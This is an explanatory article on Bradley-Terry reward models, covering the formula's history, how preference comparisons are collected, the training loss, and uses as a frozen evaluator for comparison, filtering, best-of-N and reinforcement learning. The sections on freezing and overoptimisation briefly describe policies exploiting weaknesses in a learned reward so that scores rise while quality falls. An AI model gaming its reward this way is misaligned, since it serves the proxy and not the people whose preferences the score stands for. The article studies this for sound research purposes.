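# Bradley-Terry Reward Models and Their Use as Frozen Evaluators

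## What a Bradley-Terry reward model is and what it is used for

A Bradley-Terry reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score. A prompt is the text someone gives a language model, such as a question or an instruction, and a response is the text the language model writes back. Developers fit the network to comparisons, each of which records which of two responses to the same prompt a person preferred, so that the difference between the two scores predicts the preference. The model is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published the formula behind the prediction in 1952.

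Reward models are a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a language model to give responses that people prefer. The language model whose responses are being scored, selected or used for training is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for any rule for choosing actions. Once developers have fitted the reward model, they usually leave it unchanged and use it in place of human judges on responses that no person has compared. How well it can replace them varies a good deal between uses.

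### Why comparisons rather than grades

People who grade essays from 0 to 100 each use their own scale. Some graders are stricter than others, and a grader's standards may drift over an afternoon. Picking the better of two essays doesn't require a scale.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, measured how much this matters. They set seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, with 100 people per task. Chance decided whether a person entered numbers or picked the larger of two items. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons, by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, and counted mistakes. Picking beat grading in all seven tasks, on errors and on time, though by very uneven margins. People judging distances between cities got 17% of direct comparisons wrong, against 46% when the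 comparison came from numerical estimates. For counting spelling mistakes the figures were 40% and 46%. (Two of the tasks, rating advertising taglines and rating search results, had no right answer, so there the researchers counted disagreements instead.)

Comparisons can capture something that grades miss, which is a little surprising because any two grades can be put in order. Shah and colleagues suggest this happens because people do not compare two things by grading each and subtracting. A grade still carries extra information, since it can take 100 values while a comparison yields one bit. Their mathematical analysis therefore favours comparisons only where the noise in them is low enough, and they advise measuring that noise first on a few items with known answers.

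Long expert texts are harder to judge. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers judge AI-written legal work on 30 tasks. For each piece, the researchers told the AI to write an excellent, a good and an intermediate version. When the lawyers compared two versions directly, they picked the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time. When they scored versions against an expert-written checklist, the one meant to be better scored higher 54.2% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The median time was 1.92 minutes for a comparison and 4.73 minutes for a checklist score.

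But the better versions also tended to be longer. The team regenerated the weaker versions to reverse which one in each pair was longer, had returning lawyers judge 300 of these pairs, and estimated that about two-thirds of the comparisons' margin over chance was associated with length. They point out that length may be part of legal quality, so this doesn't prove bias. Still, of the two arguments for comparisons, speed is the better supported. A reward model fitted to choices like these will probably learn to favor length along with whatever else influenced the lawyers.

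### The formula

Write $r(A)$ for the score of response A and $r(B)$ for the score of response B to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model is the assumption that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The formula depends on the two scores only through the score gap, $r(A) - r(B)$.

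| Score gap | Probability that a person prefers A | Odds in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 |

A gap of −1 gives 27%, which is 100% minus the 73% for a gap of 1. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so each extra point multiplies the odds by $e$, about 2.72. Scores of 5 and 4 give the same 73% as scores of −3 and −4. Adding the same amount, called an offset, to all the scores for one prompt leaves the gaps unchanged, so a score has no natural zero.

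The network is usually a language model with a small linear layer attached, which turns the model's internal state at the end of the response into a single number. Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, explains this design with code. Training raises the probability that the formula assigns to the recorded preferences.

### Where the formula came from

The central idea predates the Bradley-Terry formula and appears in the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. Thurstone noted that an observer who compares the same two handwriting specimens on different occasions does not always choose the same one, and concluded that perceived quality fluctuates. The closer two specimens are in quality, the more often these fluctuations reverse their order. The share of judgements that favour one specimen therefore measures the difference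 in quality between the two, even though nobody has graded either.

Thurstone defined the scale so that the fluctuations follow the normal curve. The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic curve instead. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) note in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that the two usually give very similar fits.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo was the first to reach the logistic version of the model, in a 1929 paper (some historians date it 1928) on the playing strength of chess players in tournaments. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, calls the paper far ahead of its time and says the field then lay mostly dormant for about 25 years. Bradley and Terry arrived at the formula independently. In the strength form of the model, each item has a positive strength, and the probability that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. A historical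 note, *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?*, reproduces Bradley and Terry's advice to judge differences by the logarithms of the strengths. A reward model now returns these logarithms as scores.

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula from the assumption that the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on what else is available. For example, if someone picks tea twice as often as coffee when those are the only drinks, adding juice may make them pick both less often, but they must still pick tea twice as often as coffee. Hamilton and colleagues go through the short proof. Luce's assumption implies that every option has a fixed strength and that its share of choices is proportional to that strength. When there are exactly two options, this gives the Bradley-Terry formula.

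The standard objection to Luce's assumption is the red bus–blue bus problem, which the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites as a reason critics find the assumption too restrictive. Suppose a commuter takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time, and then a blue bus, identical except for its paint, joins the route. Luce's assumption now requires each option to get a third of the trips, although the sensible guess is that the car keeps its half and the buses split the rest. The problem doesn't arise when the commuter only chooses between two options at a time, because giving all three equal strengths fits every such choice.

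The assumption requires the odds of preference to multiply along a chain of pairs. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, then 88% must prefer A to C. If only 60% do, no set of scores can match all three percentages exactly.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought the formula into deep learning. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip, and a neural network learned a reward from their choices. The team compared the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. They found that comparisons were easier for people than numerical scores "in some domains", though later summaries sometimes overstate this finding.

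Zermelo's method gives each player a separate number, so a player who has never played has none. A reward model uses a neural network to compute the number from the content of a response, so it can score a response that did not exist when the comparisons took place. This also distinguishes reward models from the public leaderboards that rank chatbots with the Bradley-Terry formula. Fang and colleagues explain that a leaderboard ranks whole AI models and gives each model a single number across all prompts.

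Most later work that applies this method to language models follows InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following successor to GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank responses, fitted a reward model to the rankings, and trained the policy to score highly on it (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The contractors preferred responses from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

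### Freezing the model

A frozen evaluator is a reward model whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay unchanged while it scores new responses.

One reason to freeze a reward model is that it then gives the same response the same score each time, apart from rounding differences between machines. Thurstone's human observers could not be relied on to repeat their judgments even within one experiment. But the frozen model also repeats its errors, so averaging its scores for the same response doesn't reduce those errors, whereas averaging over many human judges removes some of their noise.

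Researchers also use reward models because human labels are expensive, which is perhaps the main reason in practice. Some experiments need so many labels that researchers use a reward model instead of people from the start.

Freezing the reward model also gives training a fixed target. Christiano and colleagues instead kept training their reward model on new comparisons while the policy trained. Because the reward could change during training, they had to choose training algorithms that tolerate this. The new comparisons kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward, a protection that a frozen evaluator lacks. Ouyang and colleagues describe a compromise in which developers hold the reward model fixed for a round of training, collect comparisons of the improved policy's outputs, and fit a new reward model for the next round. However, most of their own comparisons came from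 policies that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

### The four main uses

The simplest use of a reward model is comparing AI models. Two policies answer the same prompts, and the one with the higher average score counts as better. Ouyang and colleagues chose among versions of their supervised policy this way. Two of them also each spent an hour writing an introductory text to make plain GPT-3 follow instructions, and they picked the text with the highest score. For their main results, they used human judges.

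Developers can also use a frozen evaluator to filter training data by scoring a large collection of responses and keeping those with high scores. Lambert describes filtering with outcome reward models, which are related networks that estimate whether an answer is correct. The procedure with a Bradley-Terry model is much the same, but its scores have no fixed zero, so using a single cut-off for all prompts is riskier than ranking responses within each prompt.

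In best-of-N selection, the policy produces N responses to one prompt and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The policy does not change. N is often small, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used values up to 60,000.

Reward models get their name from the last use, reinforcement learning, where the score serves as the reward. Training adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward as the policy moved away from its starting point.

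Comparing and filtering use the score on responses that already exist. Best-of-N sampling and training both look for responses with high scores, so they also find ones that the reward model scores too highly. Past some point, responses can get worse as their scores rise, which is called overoptimisation.

### Proxy score, gold score and KL divergence

To study that effect, researchers need two measurements of the same response. The proxy score is the one that selection or training pushes up. The gold score is a separate measure that the experimenters take as the truth. Ideally people would provide it, but Gao and colleagues needed far too many judgements for that, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those comparisons and used the smaller models'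 scores as proxies. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the same design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. Such experiments show precisely how a proxy departs from the gold model, but they can't show how the gold model departs from human judgement.

The researchers also need to know how hard the optimisation has pushed. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the policy as it was before optimisation:

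$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

For a prompt $x$, the KL divergence is the average, over responses $y$ sampled from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy. It is zero if the two policies give the same probabilities. A policy that drops responses making up half of the reference policy's probability and doubles the probability of each of the rest has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69.

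Gao and colleagues calculate the divergence for best-of-N as $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which gives 0.64 for N = 4, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10 for N = 60,000. Raising N from 1,000 to 60,000 therefore adds only about four units. They also found that reinforcement learning requires far more divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the gold score and to damage it, so divergences are comparable only within one method.

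### What it takes to certify a claim

A score certifies a claim if it supports that claim with a known error rate under stated conditions. "This response scored 4.2, so it is good" gives neither an error rate nor conditions. Ouyang and colleagues came closer when they split their contractors into five groups, fitted reward models to the choices of four groups, and tested them on the fifth. The models picked the response that the fifth group preferred 69.6% of the time.

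For pairs like those in the test, the higher score predicts which response a contractor from the same pool would prefer, with an error rate of about 30%. This is weak evidence of a preference, though the contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. The result does not cover a lawyer's preferences, prompts in Finnish, or the responses of a policy after training against the score, because the experiment did not measure error rates for them.

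## Collecting comparisons and fitting the model

### Who does the comparing

The comparisons can come from people or from other AI models. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected theirs from people for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. For each prompt, two language models from a pool of 17 each wrote a response. Three to five annotators independently judged the pair on a six-step scale, from one response being much better to the other being much better, and explained their judgment in a sentence or two. Science questions went to people with a relevant degree, code to people who had worked as software engineers, and prompts in other languages to fluent speakers. The annotators could search the web but couldn't use a language model. More than 6,400 people produced about 40,000 comparisons.

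Using a language model as the judge is much cheaper than using people. GPT-4 labelled the public dataset UltraFeedback, for example. Wang and colleagues object that such labels can be no more accurate than the judge, and that GPT-4 tends to favour its own responses. An earlier paper from the same NVIDIA group, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), offers some evidence for this concern. It compares a reward model fitted to human labels with a rival whose training data seem to include GPT-4's judgements. The two models scored within about two points of each other on difficult test pairs where people had decided the right answer, but the rival led by 11 to 19 points where GPT-4 had decided it. The most likely explanation is that a reward model fitted to an AI judge's labels learns that judge's preferences, and that a test with the same judge then overstates how good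 the model is.

AI judges agree with people on clear cases. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, student annotators agreed with one another on 70% of comparisons about helpfulness and 86% of those about harmlessness. Where all three annotators agreed, an AI judge matched their choice on 85% of the helpfulness pairs and 98% of the harmlessness pairs. Those pairs are presumably easier, so the higher figures are not evidence that the judge outperforms the students.

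Agreement among AI judges is even weaker evidence. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) tested how a set of AI-labelled comparisons changes when a different AI judge supplies the labels. The direction of preference stayed the same in 91.7% of pairs and reversed in only 1.2%. The dataset is therefore stable across judges, but four judges can make the same mistake, and a lawyer might disagree with all of them.

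Some comparisons involve no labeller. *IdeaReward* (2026), a reward model for research ideas, was trained partly on pairs that its developers built from old peer reviews and citation counts. Its scores therefore predict, to some extent, which ideas get cited, and these may not be the good ones.

### Agreement and ties

Human labellers often disagree. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study, labellers agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons. Agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest pairs to about 85% on easier ones. Taking the majority of three labels raised the labellers' agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

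Agreement of 73% implies that about 16% of labels are wrong, not 27%, if each pair has a right answer and labellers independently miss it at the same rate $e$. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so $(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.73$, which gives $e \approx 0.16$. These assumptions are crude, since real errors cluster on close pairs and some pairs have no right answer, but the estimate is useful for judging which training method suits human data.

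Published agreement figures can be much higher than agreement on the raw labels because disagreements are filtered out. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement and counts large disagreements more heavily. Kappa was 0.489 on the raw labels. It rose to 0.843 after they kept the three most similar labels for each pair and discarded the 10% of pairs where those three still differed by more than two steps. Discarding pairs whose average label rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. The 0.890 reported for the later dataset was also calculated after similar filtering. Most of the improvement comes from removing disagreement, so the final figure describes the remaining pairs and is little guide to how often people agree.

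The pairs that average to zero are effectively ties, and they made up 22% of the sample. The annotators had no "equally good" option, because the researchers wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, but one person's slight preference for A often cancelled another's for B. The Bradley-Terry formula has no outcome for a tie either, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the model's limitations. Extensions with a third outcome, which Fang and colleagues cite, have existed since the late 1960s. A simple alternative is to count a tie as half a win for each side, which pulls the score gap towards zero. In the HelpSteer datasets, ties are left out of training on the grounds that they add noise.

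Leaving out ties removes the pairs that would train the model to score two responses about equally. Majority voting has a related effect. If 75% of people prefer A to B, a majority of three raters will prefer A 84% of the time, and the score gap that fits the majority's verdicts is 1.69 instead of 1.10. A reward model fitted to such labels predicts the verdict of a small panel, so its score gaps overstate how confident anyone should be about a single person's preference.

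Whether filtering improves the reward model seems to depend on the data. The OpenAI researchers found that their filtering generally hurt accuracy. Their labels came from contractors they had trained for one task, so their dataset probably contained less bad data than a collection from dozens of public sources.

### Which pairs to compare

Two responses from the same language model to the same prompt are often similar in quality. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how much this matters, using a large reward model in place of human labellers. They used it to score ten responses to each prompt, then built pairs from either the two middle-ranked responses or the best and the worst. Reward models fitted to the middle-ranked pairs often failed to select better responses at all. Randomly drawn pairs had about the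 same average score difference as the middle-ranked pairs, which is discouraging because most projects collect random pairs.

They suggest comparing responses to different prompts. In their experiments, this produced clearly better reward models, especially where the responses to a single prompt were alike. But a reward model stood in for the human labellers. A reward model can score any response, whereas a person has no clear criterion for deciding whether a good pancake recipe beats a good summary of a lease. And if the stand-in was itself fitted to comparisons within prompts, as reward models usually are, the differences between its scores across prompts contain arbitrary offsets. An experiment with human labellers would be needed to show whether the method also works with their judgments.

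Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explain theoretically why some sets of pairs are easier to learn from. One of the two quantities that matter in their account is the margin of a pair, which is the size of its true score gap. If the error in the estimated gap is smaller than the margin, the model still ranks the two responses correctly, so pairs with wide margins can be ranked correctly even when the error is large.

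Connectivity determines how large the error is likely to be. Take any two candidate scoring functions $f$ and $g$. Connectivity is the smallest possible value of

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{average of } (\Delta f - \Delta g)^2 \text{ over the compared pairs}}{\text{variance of } f - g \text{ within each test prompt, averaged over prompts}},$$

where $\Delta f$ is the score gap under $f$. The numerator measures how far the training comparisons can tell the two functions apart, and the denominator how far they differ on the responses that will need scoring. Suppose that people compare answers with jokes only against other answers with jokes, and plain answers only against plain ones. Adding 5 to the score of every answer with a joke then changes no gap in the training data, but it changes the order of many test pairs. In that case λ is zero and more data of the same kind won't help. If each response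 simply has its own free score, λ reduces to a standard measure of how hard it is to cut the comparison graph (responses as points, comparisons as links) into two pieces.

The two quantities come together in a guarantee on accuracy, meaning the share of test pairs that the model orders correctly. For any threshold $k$,

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \Pr(\text{margin} \ge k) \;-\; \frac{D \cdot C}{k^2 \lambda},$$

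where $D$ is a constant and $C$ measures the flexibility of the network relative to the number of comparisons. $C$ usually shrinks with the square root of that number. So if connectivity halves, the same guarantee needs about four times as many comparisons, and if all margins halve it needs about sixteen times as many. These are worst-case figures and real training may be much kinder.

In their experiments on artificial data, spacing the true scores evenly without changing their order let models learn the order from fewer comparisons, though the advantage faded as the data grew. Pairing every response with either very bad or very good opponents lowered both connectivity and accuracy. Low connectivity consistently went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing opponents to raise connectivity helped only where margins were already wide.

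They also fitted a small reward model to 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested all four models on UltraFeedback prompts.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF lean towards safety questions, whereas SHP comes from online forums. Pukdee and colleagues take the result as support for the theory, since SHP beats both safety datasets despite narrower margins. The support is thin because UltraFeedback was tested on its own kind of prompt, which gave it an advantage, PKU-SafeRLHF did no worse than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity, and four datasets are too few to separate two causes. The test labels also came from another reward model. Still,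 a team can compute connectivity before paying for more labels, and the practical advice to compare the kinds of response that will later need scoring seems sound.

### A recipe for 26 million comparisons

The other question is how much effort to put into each label. One of the best-documented answers comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a family of eight open reward models with up to 8 billion parameters. The team started with 40 million comparisons from public datasets and trained on 26 million.

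They began with about a million comparisons and ran eight rounds of checking, in each of which people verified a small set of pairs. These people could use search engines, run code and consult language models, but had to make the final judgement themselves. The team calls this human annotation, though the HelpSteer3 rules would have forbidden part of it. The researchers then fitted a reward model to AI-labelled pairs, tested it on the human-verified ones, and searched the unchecked pool for pairs similar to those it did worse on. They took up to eight similar pairs for each one the model got wrong, four for one it got right with a predicted probability of 60%, and one at 90%. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-verified examples in their prompts.

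No human checked the remaining tens of millions of pairs. If the best reward model so far agreed with a pair's existing label, the label was kept. Otherwise, the language models judged the pair again. A separate reward model, fitted only to the human-verified pairs, provided a further check. A wrong label still survives if the reward models make the same mistake.

To find out which steps mattered, Liu and colleagues added them one at a time and measured the average score on a set of reward model benchmarks. Adding 12 million unchecked comparisons did not improve the reward model. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, which could be due to chance, while human filtering added 2.3 points. Showing the language models human-verified examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with showing them none.

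A further experiment varied what the human annotators had to work with, starting from a model that scored 71.0. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators had notes on what a good response to that prompt would need, and 3.2 points when they had the full protocol and its tools. The three groups of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone relabelled them, so there is no good evidence that the 0.4-point gain is real. The means to check facts and run code seem to be what helped. The experiment covered only the first of the eight rounds, because repeating them all would have taken too long.

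When the team reversed the labels on the 14 million discarded pairs and added them back, scores rose again, so by the standard of those benchmarks the original labels were wrong more often than right. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 comparisons from an early version of the checked data passed the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Scores also depended on the starting language model. With the same training data, a model of about 8 billion parameters averaged 85.8 when built on Llama 3.1 and 79.3 when built on Qwen3.

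### The network and its loss

The linear layer that returns the score takes the place of the layer that predicted the next token (a token is a word or part of a word). Engineers call the rest of the language model the backbone, and it reads the prompt and response together. Lambert's example code takes the internal state $h$ at the last real token and ignores any padding after it. The backbone works from left to right, so only the state at the end can reflect the whole response. The score is

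$$r = w^\top h + b,$$

with weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that cancels out of every score gap. Backbones range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), and the larger ones generally cope better with unfamiliar responses.

Training runs both responses through the same network and computes the gap Δ, the preferred response's score minus the other's. The loss for the pair is

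$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta).$$

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the recorded choice, so minimising its sum over all the pairs is maximum likelihood estimation. The slope of the loss is

$$\frac{dL}{d\Delta} = -\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big),$$

and each training step raises the preferred score and lowers the other one in proportion to the gradient weight $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$.

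| Gap Δ | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

An untrained model with a gap of 0 therefore starts at a loss of 0.693, which is a useful check that the code works. Once a pair's gap reaches 4, the pair has almost no further influence. In the other direction, the weight keeps rising towards 1 as the model gets a pair more badly wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes the weighting as a way of concentrating on hard examples, but it is not quite right that pairs with similar scores have the largest gradients. This matters for noisy data because a mislabelled pair counts as badly wrong when the model has learned to order it correctly, and that is when its gradient is largest.

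### A fit by hand

When each response has its own free score, a small example can be worked out by hand. Suppose A beats B in 3 of 4 comparisons, B beats C in 3 of 4, and A beats C in 9 of 10. The odds are 3 to 1, 3 to 1 and 9 to 1, and their natural logarithms are 1.10, 1.10 and 2.20. Only the differences between scores matter, so C's score can be set to 0. B's score is then 1.10 and A's is 2.20, which matches all three results. The fit is exact only because the odds of A beating C equal the product of the other two odds (3 × 3 = 9).

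Gradient descent reaches the same solution. When each response's score is a free parameter, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to that score is the response's actual number of wins minus the number expected under the current scores.

| Response | Actual wins | Predicted wins, all scores 0 | Predicted wins, scores 2.20, 1.10, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 14 | 7 | 12 |
| B | 4 of 8 | 4 | 4 |
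| C | 2 of 14 | 7 | 2 |

The first step raises A's score and lowers C's by the same amount, leaving B's unchanged. The scores stop changing once each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins. The total loss falls from 12.48 to 7.75, and it can't reach zero because A lost twice. If the three win rates had been inconsistent with one another, each response's total predicted wins would still have matched its actual total, but the predicted win rates for individual pairs would have been off.

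### Why the scores can run to infinity

If A wins all 14 of its comparisons, no finite score predicts that total, because σ is always below 1. Each increase in A's score lowers the loss a little more, so the best estimate is infinite.

As Fang and colleagues explain, Lester Ford showed in 1957 that a finite best estimate exists if and only if, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, some member of each group has beaten some member of the other. There is therefore no finite best estimate if even one item is undefeated.

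Sun and colleagues point out that a typical reward model dataset has one comparison for every two responses, so almost every response has either won or lost its only comparison. If each response had its own free score, fitting the model would push the gap between the scores in every such pair to infinity. Sharing a network limits this because the same weights score every response, so when labels conflict on similar pairs, a change that widens one gap narrows another. But a backbone with billions of parameters can usually memorise its training set. Once it orders every training pair correctly, doubling the weights $w$ doubles every gap and lowers the loss, and this can be repeated without limit.

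A common remedy is to add a penalty on large scores. Suppose A beat B in all 4 comparisons, and we add $\tfrac{c}{2}\,(r_A^2 + r_B^2)$ to the loss. With $c = 1$, the gap $r_A - r_B$ is 1.48, which predicts that A wins 81% of the time. With $c = 0.1$, the gap is 3.18, which predicts 96%. The penalty keeps the gap finite, but its size depends on $c$, which the comparisons don't determine. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a penalty of this kind to score small groups of attempts by a coding agent at the same task. It schedules 20 of the 28 possible comparisons for a group of eight, so undefeated attempts must be fairly common.

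The other remedy is to stop training early. The gradient shrinks as a gap grows, so for a single undefeated response, each doubling of the number of training steps adds only about 0.69 to the gap. Stopping after a fixed number of steps therefore gives a moderate value, but this value again depends on the stopping time as well as the evidence.

Large reward gaps are hard to estimate even when they are finite. Sun and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions, a network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss learns the true preference probabilities as comparisons accumulate. But an error in the probability $p$ produces an error in the gap roughly $1/(p(1-p))$ times as large, a factor of 4 when $p$ is 50%, 11 at 90% and 101 at 99%. Sun and colleagues conclude that comparisons should be between responses of similar quality, although pairs of very different quality worked better in their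 own experiments. The recommendation and the result are compatible if the aim differs, since pairs of very different quality train a model well to rank responses but poorly to estimate the size of the gap.

### Rankings, margins, centring and epochs

Developers often ask people to rank several responses at once. Lambert describes how the InstructGPT team had contractors rank between 4 and 9 responses and then split each ranking into all its pairs, giving 6 pairs from 4 responses and 36 from 9. When the team shuffled these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted, doing well on the training pairs at the expense of new ones. Each response in a ranking of 9 appears in 8 pairs, so the model trained on it 8 times in a single pass through the data. The team solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step and averaging their losses.

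The 36 pairs also aren't independent. There are 362,880 ways to rank 9 responses, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 independent choices could carry. Fang and colleagues note that the usual fit ignores this dependence. It can still estimate the scores, but error margins should be based on the number of prompts, not pairs. Pairs taken from a ranking also can't show circular preferences, because someone who ranks A above B and B above C can't also report preferring C to A. A loss based on the Plackett-Luce model uses the whole ranking, which it treats as a choice of the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. The early open Starling models used this loss, which is the same as the Bradley-Terry loss when there are two responses.

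If annotators record how much better one response is than the other, training can use that too. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin $m$ from the reward gap $\Delta$ inside the loss, $-\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$, with a larger $m$ for stronger preferences. A pair's loss then falls to 0.693 only when the gap reaches $m$. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 because the gains had dwindled. Training with the margin also inflates the gaps, so $\sigma(\Delta)$ no longer estimates the probability of a preference.

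In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues instead tried putting $m$ outside the logarithm, $-m \log \sigma(\Delta)$, which amounts to repeating a strong preference two or three times in the data. They fitted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with each loss, starting either from the ordinary language model or from one they had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. The figures are scores on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts with a better and a worse response to each.

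| Loss | Started from the language model | Started from the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin inside | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weight outside | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The outside weight scores higher both times, by about a point. This is encouraging but not decisive, because chance alone moves a score of 92 by half a point or more on a test of this size, and the researchers had tuned the learning rate separately for each loss. But Liu and colleagues, who used the plain loss, compared several reward models built on the same 27-billion-parameter backbone, and every variant with a modified loss scored lower than the plain one on average over a wider set of benchmarks. They don't claim that this holds for other backbones.

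Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the loss, so all the scores can drift together during training. The best model in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, for example, gave benchmark responses scores between −33.5 and 2.65. Centring corrects this drift. Developers can subtract a constant after training, as the InstructGPT team did so that human-written answers averaged zero, or subtract a running mean. They can also add a small multiple of $(r_A + r_B)^2$ to the loss during training. Unlike the penalty on large scores above, this term pulls the average of the two scores towards zero without directly shrinking the gap between them. It keeps the scores in a convenient range for reinforcement learning, but it doesn't make zero a meaningful standard, since the average training pair ends up near zero whether its responses are good or terrible.

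Lambert says reward models are usually trained for one epoch (one pass over the training data) to avoid overfitting. This fits the argument about infinite gaps, since a second pass mostly widens gaps that already have the right sign. Recent recipes do the same. *IdeaReward* used one epoch, with 256 comparisons per training step and learning rates of 0.000009 for a Llama backbone and 0.00002 for a Qwen one. Liu and colleagues started with much the same settings and later raised the number of comparisons per step to 10,240. The final quality didn't change, but training took about 35% less computation.

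### Whether the loss has to be Bradley-Terry

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to pick the best response only needs to rank responses in the right order. Any scoring function that rises whenever the true score rises will pick the same winner as the true score, even if it predicts preference percentages badly. They call this property order consistency.

Their alternative ignores which responses were paired. It puts every response that won its comparison in one class and every response that lost in another, then trains an ordinary classifier to tell the classes apart. The score is the classifier's output before it is converted to a probability. A practical advantage is that almost any classification software will work, including decision trees.

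They compared the approaches in more than 12,000 runs, with six language models and two datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. As before, a large reward model supplied the labels, and the researchers added errors at rates from 5% to 38%, mostly on close pairs. Each fitted model then picked the best of 500 responses, and the large reward model scored its choice. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as errors increased, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

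By the rough calculation above, single human labels are wrong about 16% of the time, which is above the 10% crossover and would favour the classifier. Majority votes and filtered datasets may well have error rates below 10%. But the experiments used small networks and decision trees fitted to fixed summaries of the text, whereas training most reward models involves retraining the whole backbone, so the crossover may not stay at 10%.

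The order of the scores is enough for best-of-N selection, but not for comparing averages. If one policy's two responses score 0 and 3, and another's both score 1.2, the first policy has the higher average, 1.5 against 1.2. Applying the logistic function to every score preserves the order of any two responses but changes the averages to 0.73 and 0.77, so the second policy's average is now higher. Comparing AI models by average score therefore depends on the spacing of the scores, and so does reinforcement learning, which raises an average score subject to a penalty for KL divergence.

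The older alternative to Bradley-Terry is regression, where people rate each response separately and the network learns to predict the rating. Earlier comparisons of the two methods usually trained them on different data, so the effect of the method couldn't be separated from the effect of the data. *HelpSteer2-Preference* avoided this by having the same annotators first rate both responses on a five-point scale and then choose between them. The best regression model scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from the same starting point scored 92.7, a negligible difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels, including the strength of preference.

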